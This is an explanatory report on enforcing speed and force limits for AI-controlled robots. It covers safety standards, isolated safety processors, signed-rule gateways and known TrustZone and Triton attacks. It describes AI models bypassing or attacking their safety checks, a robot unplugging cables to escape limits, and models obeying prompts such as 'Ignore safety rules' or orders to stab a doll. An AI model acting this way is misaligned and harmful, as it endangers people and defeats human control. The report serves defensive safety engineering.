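*Machine Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a university text, defines a safety function as everything from the sensors to the device that acts. For a speed limit on an arm, that means the joint sensors, the program that compares their readings with the limit, and the circuit that cuts the motor power. The failure rates of these parts add up, so a very reliable processor cannot make up for a poor sensor.

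The two scales in common use are performance levels (PL), which run from a to e and come from the machinery standard ISO 13849, and safety integrity levels (SIL), which come from IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems. Both depend on how often a function is likely to have a dangerous failure, meaning one that leaves it unable to protect anyone. The table uses Lundteigen's figures, with the rates also converted into years of continuous operation.

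| Performance level | Integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time to a dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | none | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| b | SIL 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

To choose a level, designers ask how badly the hazard could injure someone, how often people are exposed to it and whether they could get out of the way. In Lundteigen's example, a circular saw has to stop when someone opens its door. The blade could kill, and the operator opens the door regularly but has room to step back, so the stop function needs level d.

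Robots usually need the same level. IBF Solutions, a consultancy, lists level d as the default for the function that limits a robot's reduced speed to 250 millimetres per second. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) explains that the 2011 robot standard required level d with a two-channel design, or the SIL equivalent. The 2025 revision also accepts a single channel with regular self-tests if the function has fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or about one every 258 years.

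### Two channels and safe torque off

A channel is a complete path from sensor to cut-off. In a two-channel speed monitor, two sensors measure each joint, two processors calculate the speed, and either processor can stop the robot. The processors also compare their results and stop the robot if they disagree, even if neither reading is over the limit.

Lundteigen gives a formula for the benefit of a second channel. Suppose each channel has dangerous failures that go unnoticed at a rate λ, engineers inspect the system at intervals of T hours, and a fraction β of the failures disable both channels at once. The pair then fails dangerously at a rate of

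((1 − β)λ)²T + βλ

With λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour, a yearly inspection (T = 8,760 hours) and β = 5%, one channel alone would fail about once in 114 years. For the pair, the first term (independent failures) is 7.9 × 10⁻⁹ per hour and the second (shared causes) is 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, for a total of about one failure in 2,000 years. Shared causes account for 86% of the pair's failure rate, so making the channels more different from each other would help more than improving each channel's own parts.

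IFA (2017), the occupational safety institute of the German accident insurers, gives contamination, overheating and short circuits as examples of shared causes of failure. Under ISO 13849, designers score their precautions against such causes using a list of eight measures and need at least 65 out of 100 points.

Either channel can stop the motors through safe torque off, a function of the drive electronics. A drive turns a typical robot motor by switching transistors on and off in a pattern that keeps the motor's magnetic field rotating. Safe torque off blocks the switching signals, so the motor cannot produce torque, whatever target the main computer sends.

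Safe torque off does not brake the robot. A moving arm coasts and a raised arm falls, so engineers fit brakes, or have the robot come to a controlled stop before removing the torque.

### Independence from the main computer

If the main computer freezes while commanding full speed, a speed monitor running on that computer may freeze too. A TrustZone monitor survives a Linux crash, but not a failure of the clock or power supply that both halves of the processor share.

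Independence also makes certification practical. Nobody can examine Linux and a large AI model as thoroughly as level d requires. If the manufacturer can show that neither affects the safety function, inspectors can concentrate on the small system that performs it.

Lundteigen explains that ISO 13849 allows a safety function to be part of the machine's ordinary control system if the manufacturer demonstrates that other functions cannot block or delay it, even when they are faulty. Manufacturers usually ensure this through physical and logical separation, and several companies sell controllers that have one processor for safety and another for everything else.

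### The safety island in NVIDIA's Halos

NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics is a current version of this idea for robots with AI planners. It combines a computer, IGX Thor, with safety software. Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, was the first company to use it, according to *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap* (Dotson, 2026).

The AI and most other software run on Thor's main processors. The same chip contains a "functional safety island", a group of small processors with their own input and output connections, power and clocks. NVIDIA rates the island's protection against random hardware faults as compatible with SIL 3, and the whole Thor chip's as compatible with SIL 2. The safety microcontroller is a separate chip on the circuit board that holds the computer.

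NVIDIA's *Functional Safety Island (FSI)* describes the island in more detail for Orin, the chip before Thor. The island has four pairs of processor cores. Both cores in a pair run the same instructions, so a difference between their results reveals a fault. The island also has its own timing crystal and voltage supply, and hardware firewalls block unwanted access from the rest of the chip. It collects error reports from the whole chip and can signal a problem to the external microcontroller. On the Orin version of the computer, that microcontroller is always on and directly controls the main chip's power, according to NVIDIA's *Safety MCU*.

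The island is therefore more separate than a TrustZone secure world, which alternates with ordinary software on the same cores. But the island and the main processor still share a piece of silicon, so overheating or physical damage could affect both. This is a good reason to have a microcontroller outside the chip. NVIDIA's product table shows that some members of the IGX Thor family have only the island.

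The island also depends on the main chip to start. On Orin, the island has no permanent memory of its own, so the main chip's boot loader copies in the island's program at each power-up. An attacker who could replace that boot loader could probably replace the island's program too. Secure boot is meant to prevent this, but NVIDIA notes that the island will also start without its security keys installed, a setting intended only for development. A manufacturer that shipped robots this way would lose part of the protection.

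Once both systems are running, they exchange messages. On Thor, these pass through a shared region of main memory, according to NVIDIA's *FSI and Safety Services Package (FSISSP) Changes*. The firewalls cannot check whether a message is sensible. If the island's program accepts a new speed limit from the main computer without further checks, a software attacker can raise the limit without breaking the isolation.

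Whether it does so depends on the robot's developer, because Halos supplies the parts and leaves much of the safety logic to customers. In NVIDIA's warehouse example, a program on the island uses reports from cameras around the building to stop a robot, change its speed or temporarily mute its onboard safety functions. NVIDIA requires a non-disclosure agreement for access to its detailed note on using the system for safety, so outsiders cannot easily judge how well a given robot uses it.

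### RV-TEE and the separate security module

Abela and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from computer security. Enclaves such as TrustZone and Intel's SGX run trusted and untrusted code on the same processor because this makes switching between them fast. Both kinds of code then share the processor's internal circuits, and Abela and colleagues consider this sharing the root cause of the attacks that researchers have demonstrated on such enclaves. Longari and colleagues, by contrast, say the known TrustZone flaws are in the surrounding software.

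Abela and colleagues propose RV-TEE, a design that moves the trusted part to a separate hardware security module, which can be anything from a USB stick to a fast expansion card. Communication with the module is slower, but the trusted part no longer shares a processor with the rest of the system. "RV" stands for runtime verification, in which a monitor program checks the behaviour of other software against written rules while that software runs.

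The monitor itself still runs on the main computer. To protect it from malware that lacks administrator rights, Abela and colleagues put it in a Linux container, which restricts what other programs can see and touch. In a test with a chat program, the container and monitoring added about 0.02% to the running time. They aim only to make tampering with the monitor's records detectable, and do not claim that the monitor can survive an attacker with full control of the computer.

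Before the system starts, the module generates a long secret key, and the owner stores a copy elsewhere. For each new log entry, the module uses a piece of the key to produce an authentication code, then overwrites that piece. An attacker who takes over later cannot recreate the used pieces, so an inspector with the copy can detect any change to the earlier entries. On a robot, such a log could help establish who raised a speed limit before an accident, but it would not prevent the arm from moving too fast.

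By 2023 they had a prototype that connected their monitoring tool, Larva, to ROS, a widely used set of robot software. It could read the messages between a robot's programs and send commands back, but the rest of the secured design was still in progress. They appear not to have published a later version for robots.

Abela and colleagues hesitate to move the monitor onto the module because such devices have limited resources and normally run only well-established security routines. A speed check needs only a few dozen comparisons, so limited resources should matter less for it than for a general monitor. But the module would also need wiring to the joint sensors and the motor power, which would effectively make it a safety controller.

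### Robots that cannot exceed the limit

Some advocates of separation would go further and remove the dangerous capability from the machine. A motor too weak to hurt anyone, for example, doesn't need a computer to restrain it. ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, partly supports this approach. Lundteigen explains that designers must first make the machine itself safer, then add protective devices, and rely on warnings and training only for the remaining risk.

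The 2025 robot standard puts such machines in Class I. Ferraro and colleagues describe a Class I robot as having no more than 10 kg of moving parts, a maximum tool speed of 250 millimetres per second and a maximum force of 50 newtons. The robot must be incapable of exceeding these limits even without any safety function, so a strong arm with a software limit does not qualify. Because so little depends on a Class I robot's safety functions, they need only reach level b, which a single channel without monitoring can achieve.

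Under the collision model in ISO/TS 15066, an unloaded arm with 10 kg of moving parts has an effective mass of 5 kg. Against a 40 kg chest the reduced mass is 4.4 kg, and at 0.25 metres per second the force peaks at about 83 newtons, well below the 280-newton limit for a brief impact. An attacker with complete control of the robot's software could not make such an unloaded arm exceed the force limit, because the motors could not move it fast enough.

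Engineers can limit a stronger machine mechanically in several ways, but each has complications. A torque-limiting clutch slips when the load on a joint becomes too high. Suppose the clutch in an arm's shoulder slips at 30 newton-metres. The arm can then press with 50 newtons at a point 0.6 metres from the shoulder, but with 150 newtons at 0.2 metres. The clutch must also hold the arm up. If the arm weighs 10 kg and its centre of mass is 0.3 metres from the shoulder, keeping it horizontal takes about 29 newton-metres, which leaves almost nothing for a load. Springs or counterweights can carry the arm's weight, but they make the machine bulkier.

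The clutch mainly limits steady pressing. It disconnects the motor in a collision, but the moving arm still has its momentum.

End stops are solid blocks that a joint cannot turn past. They set a firm limit on range, provided they are strong enough to stop the arm at full speed. But they limit the angle of each joint separately, so they cannot easily keep a tool out of an irregular space, such as the area around a worker's chair. They also cannot stop a robot that walks or drives from leaving its work area.

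With a fixed supply voltage, a cap on the supply current limits the robot's power, which is force multiplied by speed, so the robot can still push harder by moving more slowly. If a motor drive can draw only 100 watts, then without losses the arm can push steadily with 100 newtons at 1 metre per second, or with up to 1,000 newtons at 0.1 metres per second if the motor is capable of it. The drive can give the motor more current than it draws from the supply by lowering the voltage. To cap the force, engineers must limit the current in the motor's windings or choose a motor that cannot produce more torque than the limit allows.

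### The cost in strength and versatility

A robot held to the Class I limits can press with only 50 newtons, so it can lift about 5 kg at most. At its top speed it takes four seconds to move its tool one metre, compared with 1.3 seconds at the default limit on the Standard Bots arm. Multiplying the force and speed limits gives 12.5 watts of useful power at the tool. That may be enough for inspecting parts or handing someone a cup, but a robot that lifts boxes or helps a patient out of bed needs far more.

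A mechanical limit is also hard to adapt to each job, because nobody on site can change the motors for every new tool or load. The manufacturer must design for the most dangerous job the robot will do, or restrict the jobs, since even 50 newtons behind the point of a knife can cause a serious wound. Ferraro and colleagues point out that an integrator who uses a Class I robot for high-risk work must raise its safety functions above level b.

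However, mechanical and electronic limits work well together. The arm in the earlier collision example has an effective mass of 10 kg and an electronic limit of 0.63 metres per second. If its motors and gears could reach 2 metres per second, an attacker who removed the electronic limit could make the arm hit a person's chest with about 890 newtons. Gearing that limited the arm to 1 metre per second would halve that force. The blow would still be well over the 280-newton limit, but no change to the software could make it harder.

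### Certificates and attackers

Performance levels do not measure resistance to attack. IFA divides the causes of failure into random hardware failures and systematic faults, which are mistakes present from the design stage, many of them in software. An attacker looks for a systematic fault and exploits it, so an average of one failure in a thousand years is little help in predicting when an attacker will cause one.

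Two identical channels give little extra protection here, because a flaw that lets an attacker take over one processor will usually work on the other. In the formula for paired channels, β rises towards 100% and the benefit of the second channel disappears. Two channels with different processors and programs would be better, because the attacker would need to find a flaw in each.

Machine safety takes some deliberate behaviour into account. IFA notes that designers must consider foreseeable misuse, including attempts to defeat a safeguard, so the assessment covers an owner who ties down a door switch. Requirements on remote attackers are newer. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025 Robots and Robotic Devices Safety* lists cybersecurity among the additions to the robot standard, where it affects safety. Lundteigen explains that the European Union's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January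 2027, also covers cybersecurity. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most concerned physical safety and that cybersecurity received less attention.

### How Triton reached a safety controller

A physically separate safety controller can be vulnerable too, as attackers showed in 2017 at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The plant used Triconex controllers, made by Schneider Electric, to shut the process down in an emergency. According to a notice from IC3, the FBI's centre for reports of internet crime, the attacks took place in June and August of that year, and the US government attributes the malware, known as Triton, to a Russian state research institute.

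The controllers were separate machines, but other computers could still reach them. Engineers need some way to load new programs, and Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* reports that the safety system at this plant was connected to the operations network, against standard practice. One part of Triton ran on an ordinary PC and communicated with the controller. CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017) reports that this part loaded a second one, which changed the controller's built-in software in memory. The attackers could then read and alter the controller's memory and run their own code there.

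The controller had a physical key switch that should have prevented this. Cisco's *How Does Triton Attack Triconex Industrial Safety Systems* explains that the controller accepts new programs only when the key is in the "program" position. Someone had left the key in that position. With the key in the "run" position, the controller would have refused the download, and the attackers would probably have needed a person on site to turn it.

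According to an official analysis quoted in Chemical Facility Security News (2018), the malicious code worked in every key position once installed, so turning the key afterwards would not have stopped it. This kind of switch protects the controller only against installation, so operators also need a way to check what is already running.

Defenders of separation can fairly reply that the plant had given up much of its protection before the attack. A controller with its key in the right position and no connection to the operations network would have been a far harder target. The attack also took a lot of preparation. IC3 says that Triton worked on only one controller model and a small range of its software versions, and Trend Micro infers that the attackers had studied such a controller closely. The attackers still did not achieve their apparent aim. OT Security Notes (2026), a set of university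 lecture notes, records that the attack failed and that the safety system shut the plant down safely.

These replies are less reassuring for robots. Preparing an attack on one plant takes a lot of work, but the same amount of work could be spread across thousands of identical robots. A collaborative robot may also need new limits whenever it gets a new tool, so its owner would use the key far more often than a refinery does and would be more tempted to leave it in place. A spring-loaded switch that returns to "run" when released would help if the owner forgets to turn it back. The switch should also disconnect the circuit that writes to the limit's memory, because if the software only reads the switch's position, an attacker who has changed the software can make it ignore the switch.

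## The case for a gateway that enforces signed rules on an AI

Engineers designed safety controllers mainly to handle faults. In *Governable AI*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) worry more about the AI model that gives the orders. They propose a gateway, a separate computer between the AI and the motors, which checks every command against rules people have written and digitally signed.

They imagine an AI that aims to cause a catastrophe, knows the source code of every component and can find every flaw in that code. They claim their gateway is provably safe even against this AI, as long as the AI cannot attack the hardware.

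### Misjudgment, manipulation and active attack

Wang and colleagues sort the threats from an AI into three classes. One is misjudgment, in which the AI gives a dangerous command by mistake. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved safely when the situations were described in text, but did so much less often when they controlled a simulated robot, in many cases because they misunderstood their surroundings. One model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so this rate does not predict how often this would happen in a home.

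In manipulation, someone else gets the AI to issue a harmful command, which takes little effort with current models. 爱范儿's *GPT-6 伤人实测曝光* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test in which the evaluator Robocurve gave AI models controlling a real two-armed robot five malicious instructions, including one to stab a baby doll. GPT-6 Astra attempted the harmful act in 97% of its trials and Claude Fable 5.1 in 80%.

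In an active attack, the AI tries to disable or bypass the safety mechanism. Wang and colleagues give no example of this happening, but most of their design addresses this threat.

They argue that training can make dangerous commands rarer but cannot rule them out, and that people react too slowly to step in, since they need at least 100 milliseconds to start moving. *Governable Individuals* (2026) supports the point about training. In its experiments, three small language models that had learned an operator's rule became generally more cautious in new situations but did not reliably apply the rule, though larger models might do better. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, also recommends treating the model as untrusted and enforcing limits in the system around it.

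### From a command to the steering

Wang and colleagues illustrate their design with a self-driving car. The AI runs on its own computer, with no direct connection to the steering, motors or brakes. A second computer, the controller, connects to those actuators, the sensors and the AI. The controller runs Linux and the rule enforcement module, and contains a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that helps it check its software at start-up.

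The module's interpreter translates rules from a restricted, nearly natural language into formal logic, so traffic experts can change the rules without help from programmers. A rule engine then applies them deterministically, so the same command in the same situation always gets the same result.

One of their sample rules reduces any steering angle above a maximum to that maximum, which depends on the car's speed. They give no formula, but a simple one would limit the sideways acceleration. A car with wheelbase L (the distance between its axles), moving at speed v with its front wheels turned by an angle δ, accelerates sideways at roughly v² tan δ / L. If the rule allows an acceleration a, the largest permitted angle is

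δ_max = arctan(aL / v²)

Suppose a is 3 metres per second squared, L is 2.7 metres, and the AI commands an angle of 10 degrees. The module reads the speed from the car's sensors. At 5 metres per second the maximum is about 18 degrees, so the command goes through unchanged. At 25 metres per second (90 km/h) the maximum is about 0.74 degrees, and the module sends that instead. On a robot arm, a similar rule could reduce a commanded speed of 2 metres per second to the stored limit.

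The module can also replace a command with "no operation", in which case the prototype's logic sends nothing to the actuators. If the previous command was to accelerate, the car might keep accelerating. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that blindly stopping a vehicle can also create a new hazard. The rule writers therefore have to specify a safe replacement for each situation, including when the AI stops sending commands, which the module would need a timer to detect.

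### How people sign the rules

The approved rules go to a signing terminal, an offline computer that can stay switched off between uses. The terminal computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and passes it to a chip in a USB key. The chip signs the hash with a private key that never leaves the chip. When the rules reach the car, the module computes the hash again and checks the signature with the matching public key. It also checks the version number before it accepts an update.

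An attacker who changes the rules while they are being sent to the car cannot produce a valid signature for the new version, but anyone could compute the checksum on the Universal Robots arm. Wang and colleagues use a separate terminal to sign the module's own code, and suggest requiring several people to sign important rules.

The controller also uses secure boot. Feng and colleagues point out that an AI model's weights usually load after secure boot has finished, so the weights need a separate check. The gateway does not depend on such a check, because its designers assume the AI cannot be trusted.

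### The assumptions and the proof

The safety claim depends on three assumptions. The first is that the AI and the machine it controls run on physically separate devices. The second is that the AI can attack through software and networks, but not through hardware. The third is that people can write rules that are adequate for foreseeable risks, though they can update the rules later.

The proof itself is short. Let c be the AI's command, s the state of the car and r the loaded rules, and let rectify(c, r, s) be the corrected command. Wang and colleagues assume that there is a set of rules q for which rectify(c, q, s) is acceptable for every command in every state. They also assume that the approved module computes rectify correctly. The signature checks then establish that the controller has loaded the approved module and the rules q, so

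module(c, r, s) = rectify(c, q, s)

and the result is acceptable by assumption.

The reasoning is sound, but the proof assumes most of what people would want proved. It covers only the module's output and takes the sensor readings behind s as true. A separate, informal analysis of nine attack paths addresses whether anything else can send commands to the motors.

The assumption that the module works correctly is the weakest part. Wang and colleagues argue that its logic is simple enough to test exhaustively or verify mathematically, which is plausible for a few comparisons. But they also suggest building it from existing rule engines such as Drools, which are much larger. The controller must also receive the AI's message and parse it to work out which command it contains before any rule applies. A signature shows only that the parser is the approved one, so if the parser has a serious flaw,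 a malformed command could take over the module while every signature remained valid.

The same problem affects Linux, which has tens of millions of lines of code. Wang and colleagues argue that an AI trying to reach the actuators directly would first have to compromise the controller's operating system, and that the start-up checks prevent this. Those checks can detect an altered copy of Linux, but they don't remove the flaws in an approved copy, all of which this AI supposedly knows.

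The cryptography is much stronger, though Wang and colleagues slightly overstate its strength. They calculate that guessing a 256-bit key would take about 6 × 10⁴⁷ years, even if everyone on Earth contributed a 128-core processor, and they say that even an infinitely intelligent AI would have no faster method. But RSA, one of the signature schemes they list, would be broken by a fast way to factor large numbers, and nobody has proved that none exists. In practice, an AI is far more likely to get past the gateway through a flaw in the parser or in Linux.

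Some later proposals make weaker claims. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), which sets out conditions for releasing high-risk AI actions, assumes that in each deployment every command passes through the checker and nobody can tamper with the checker. *Governed Individuation* (2026) also has a theorem, but it reduces safety to a verifier's remaining error, which the paper's experiments measure under attack.

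An adequate set of rules must also cover sequences of commands that look harmless one at a time. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes in its threat model software agents that split a harmful plan into innocent-looking steps. The same problem can arise with a car. At 25 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 45 metres to stop. A rule that starts braking only when a wall is 20 metres away acts too late, even if every earlier command was within the speed limit.

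### What the prototype covers

To test the module, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, plan routes on square grids. Whenever the model proposed a move off the road, the module rejected it and returned the reason, and the model tried again. Without the module, the model succeeded in 90% of runs on three-by-three maps and 10% on seven-by-seven maps. With it, the model succeeded every time. The experiment shows that the module can correct mistakes when there is time for another attempt, but it did not include momentum, which can keep a real robot moving after a command is rejected.

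In other tests, Linux refused to load the module or the rules after someone had altered the files. In the prototype, a small program attached to the Linux kernel reserves the actuator device for the module and blocks every other process, even one with administrator rights. This barrier is useful, but because software enforces it, it fails if an attacker gains control of the kernel, a weakness that the hardware trap in TRUST.IO does not have.

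Wang and colleagues report no timings and no tests on a vehicle or robot. They list deployment in real settings, including robotics, as future work.

### Gateways on real robots

Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to *Governable AI*, but other researchers have built gateways for robots. In *ROSClaw*, Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues (2026) describe one that connects AI models to robots and checks each action before passing it on. They used it on a wheeled robot, a four-legged Go2 and a G1 humanoid. On the wheeled robot, it rejected direct speed commands above 1 metre per second and blocked access to any function outside an approved list.

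Four AI models received prompts such as "Ignore safety rules". On the wheeled robot, between 9% and 43% of the prompts led to at least one forbidden command, depending on the model. The gateway blocked every forbidden command on this robot and the other two. This is better evidence for robots than results from a grid map, because the same fixed check worked with models that behaved very differently. But the scores came from the gateway's own decisions, so the experiment could not reveal any dangerous command the gateway failed to recognise.

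Cardenas and colleagues describe their checks as "not formal safety certificates". The speed limit applies only to direct commands, but a model can also send a destination to the robot's navigation program, which then controls the movement. The gateway uses ordinary software without signed rules or a security chip, so it tests filtering but not resistance to tampering.

Their timings also show why a moving machine cannot rely on rejecting a command and asking the model for another. The models took 1.3 to 2.3 seconds on average to respond, and a car at 25 metres per second travels 32 to 58 metres in that time. Some models also kept repeating blocked commands. Immediately reducing an excessive command to the limit, as in the steering example, avoids this delay.

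*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that keeps monitoring an action after approving it. In 1,000 simulated trials, it intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed partway through a task, it reduced the share of cases in which the robot carried on unsafely from 100% to 22.2%. These are large improvements, but a force limit that fails in even a few per cent of cases would be hard to accept.

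*LEASH* (Huang, 2026) uses AI models as the gates. They review the task, each action and each irreversible step, using images of the scene. Huang reports that this reduced harm with all six models tested, in simulation and on physical robots. Unlike a fixed speed limit, an AI gate can take context into account, such as a child standing near a knife. But it can also make mistakes, so it would work best alongside a fixed limit.

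### Separate computers or one chip

An AI on a physically separate computer can do much less harm, because even with full administrator rights there, it can only send messages to the controller. In an enclave design, the AI may share a processor and memory with the checker, so the checker's protection depends entirely on the chip's isolation. A heavy AI workload may also delay the checker. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists separate real-time controllers as one way to prevent this.

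But if an attacker takes over Linux on the controller, perhaps through a maintenance connection, nothing in the gateway prototype stops them from commanding the motors. Enclaves were meant to fix this weakness, and an enclave can still enforce the limit if it controls the motor interface. A designer could combine the gateway and the enclave by running the rule module in the secure world of the controller's processor.

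The main drawbacks of separation are a second computer, its wiring and some delay. *Toward a Modular Architecture for Embedded Agent Systems at the Edge* (Rüb and Gerhards, 2026) estimates a round trip of 100 to 500 milliseconds when the AI runs in the cloud. An arm moving at 1 metre per second covers 10 to 50 centimetres in that time. Two computers inside the same robot can communicate much faster. Either way, a checker beside the motors doesn't have to wait for the AI before enforcing a limit. Rüb and Gerhards therefore keep a simple, hard-coded check on the device, although they have not tested their design.

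The table compares the two designs against the five adversaries, assuming that the trusted code has no serious flaws.

| Adversary | Does an enclave protect the limit? | Does the gateway protect the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Remote software attacker | Yes, if the enclave controls the motors | Yes on the AI's computer; on the controller, only while Linux holds |
| AI planner | Yes, if the enclave controls the motors | Yes, even if the AI controls its own computer |
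| Owner who wants more speed | Only if the settings page cannot change the limit | Yes, unless the owner can sign rules |
| Insider with signing keys | No | Only if other people must also sign |
| Physical attacker | Not in the designs described so far | No, because Wang and colleagues exclude hardware attacks |

Excluding hardware attacks is more reasonable for a car than for a robot with hands. As an example of an attack outside their scope, Wang and colleagues describe an AI that uses a robot to solder the actuators' circuits to the AI's output. A car cannot do that to itself, but a capable humanoid might be able to open a panel or unplug a cable, on itself or on the robot next to it. The gateway's force and speed limits would not prevent this, because unplugging a cable takes little force or speed.

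## Whether enclave isolation withstands attacks by software

To make a robot move faster than its speed limit, an attacker has to change the limit, change the code that enforces it or stop that code from running. An attack that writes to the enclave's memory or runs code there can do all three. Leaking a secret from the enclave doesn't do any of them by itself, and reading the speed limit gains the attacker nothing because anyone can usually find it on the settings page.

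A leak still matters if the secret is a key. An attacker with a copied attestation key could sign a statement that the robot is running the approved checker when it isn't, but would still need another way to disable the checker. A leaked sealing key is more dangerous because some designs keep the limit encrypted in ordinary storage, and an attacker with the key could encrypt a higher limit that the enclave would accept.

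The key that signs new limits can stay off the robot, as it does in the gateway design. That removes the most valuable secret an attacker could steal from the robot.

### The record on phones

Most of the evidence comes from phones, which have used TrustZone for much longer than robots have. Cerdeira, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *SoK*, collected 207 reports of flaws from 2013 to mid-2018, mainly in the TrustZone software of five suppliers. Of the 187 they sorted by programming error, 121 involved trusted code that did not check its inputs or outputs properly, and another 32 were mistakes in protecting memory. Only four were side channels, which leak secrets through indirect signs such as timing. So most of the known flaws were of a kind that might let an attacker alter something.

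The secure world on these phones contained far more than a safety check would need. It had its own small operating system and "trusted apps" for jobs such as recognising fingerprints and playing copy-protected films. The film app alone accepted 70 commands. In 2016 the researcher Gal Beniamini took over this app on phones with Qualcomm chips, then used a second flaw to take over the trusted operating system. *ReZone* (2022) uses these two flaws to argue that the trusted operating system has more privileges than it should. An attacker with that much control could change a speed limit on the same chip, even if the speed check had no flaws.

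Cerdeira and colleagues also found that the trusted software lacked defences that are normal on a PC. Modern operating systems load programs at unpredictable addresses, which makes memory errors harder to exploit. None of the five trusted kernels loaded itself at an unpredictable address, and Qualcomm's gave its trusted apps only about 9 bits of randomness, or about 512 possible addresses.

Of the 124 flaws with an official severity score, 43% (53) were critical, compared with 15% of flaws in Linux over the same period. Linux had many more flaws in total but is also far larger. Qualcomm accounted for 92 of the 124, perhaps only because it reported flaws more diligently than its competitors.

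### Memory errors in trusted code

A memory error lets a program read or write outside the memory it is supposed to use. *GlobalConfusion* (Busch, Mao and Payer, 2024) traced a family of these errors to the standard interface for trusted apps, which the industry association GlobalPlatform publishes. A program in the normal world can send a trusted app up to four parameters with each command. Each is either a number or a reference to a block of memory, and a label indicates which. The standard leaves the app's developer to check the label. If the developer forgets, an attacker can send a number that the app will treat as a memory address.

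Busch and colleagues scanned 14,777 trusted apps from five manufacturers and found that developers had missed the check in 33 of 131 cases. Nine of these flaws were publicly known, manufacturers had quietly fixed another ten, and 14 were new. The researchers used one of the new flaws on a Xiaomi phone to control which instruction an app would run next. An attacker with that control can usually run their own code.

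If a speed checker had this flaw, an attacker in Linux could overwrite the limit. If the flaw were in a different trusted app, the attacker would normally need a second flaw to reach the limit. *Not To Be Trusted*, a CCC conference talk, describes one such combination, which gets from ordinary software on a Xiaomi phone to the highest privilege level in its secure world. It uses the GlobalPlatform flaw, the loading of old trusted programs and some new findings.

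Busch and colleagues propose that each app declare in advance which types of parameter it expects, and that the trusted operating system reject everything else. If a developer forgets the declaration, the command fails instead of running unsafely. Adding this to OP-TEE took 427 lines of code, and it blocked an attack on an app from which the researchers had deliberately removed the type check. Programmers can also use a language that prevents most memory errors. The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) describes RustZone, a system that uses Rust for this purpose.

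A limit checker can avoid the label problem more simply by accepting no memory references. The targets for six joints fit in a fixed-length message that contains only numbers.

Researchers are still finding new flaws. *TÄMU* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an emulator for testing closed trusted apps on an ordinary computer. Its summary reports 17 previously unknown flaws in 67 apps.

OP-TEE, which Hasan and Mohan used for their rover, also had several flaws in 2026. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-55954* (2026) describes a small counting error in a hashing routine that could overwrite a large part of the trusted kernel's memory. According to the entry, the likely effect is a crash, not a takeover. Debian's *CVE-2026-71968* covers an error in the code that loads trusted apps, which an attacker could exploit only if they could load a signed app. Both errors could corrupt the kernel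 that a speed checker on OP-TEE relies on, even though neither involved checking limits.

### Requests that misuse the enclave's privileges

An attacker can sometimes get trusted code to act for them without taking it over. *Aster* (2024) explains how a malicious phone app can do this by exploiting the secure world's access to all of the normal world's memory. The malicious app cannot read the Linux kernel's memory itself, so it sends a trusted app an address in that memory. If the trusted app does not check whether the sender may use the address, it reads the contents and returns them. Cerdeira and colleagues describe "boomerang" attacks of this kind that can also write to the kernel.

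On a robot, a boomerang attack would give someone control of Linux but would not change a limit in secure memory. The limit is at risk when trusted code also accepts addresses inside the secure world. Trusted Firmware-M, an open-source package for the secure world of Arm microcontrollers, had this problem in versions 1.6.0 to 2.1.0. According to its *Advisory TFMV-8* (2024), messages from the normal world could contain unchecked addresses, and the trusted code might write to one of them when a request failed. NVD's *CVE-2024-45746*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, states that an attacker could write anywhere in the secure firmware. A single write to the right address could change a speed limit.

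The remedy is to check every address and length before using it, and to write nothing back after an error. Programmers have to do this everywhere, and they don't always remember to. Trusted Firmware-M's *Advisory TFMV-10* (2026) reports the same omission in the code that sets up the message queues on two families of chips.

Automatic checks would be more dependable. *MATEE* (2026) proposes one for larger Arm processors. The check uses pointer authentication, a hardware feature that attaches a short cryptographic code to a memory address. On a microcontroller, a designer could use the memory protection unit to make the limit read-only after start-up. A stray write would then cause a fault and leave the limit unchanged.

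### Errors at the crossing between the two worlds

Many Arm microcontrollers have a secure world and a normal world, and code in either can call functions in the other. The processor stores the return address on a stack in secure memory, which the normal world cannot access. The secure world has two such stacks. *Armv8-M Secure Stack Sealing* (Ramalingam, Grocutt and Smith, 2020) explains that code in the normal world could make the processor return through the wrong one. If that stack was empty, the processor would take its return address from whatever data lay beyond it.

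An attacker who could influence that data might make the processor skip the speed check or jump to the routine that stores a new limit. However, Trusted Firmware-M's *Advisory TFMV-1* (2020) says that a crash is the most likely result and that a takeover would require a separate vulnerability.

A crash of the trusted code can still be dangerous on a robot, because nothing enforces the limit if the motors keep following commands from the normal world. The robot needs a separate timer circuit that cuts motor power when the trusted code stops responding.

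Ramalingam and colleagues recommend ending each stack with a value that can never be a valid return address, so that a false return causes a fault. They call this "stack sealing", which is unrelated to sealing data under a key. It takes only eight bytes per stack, but the developers of the trusted code have to know about it.

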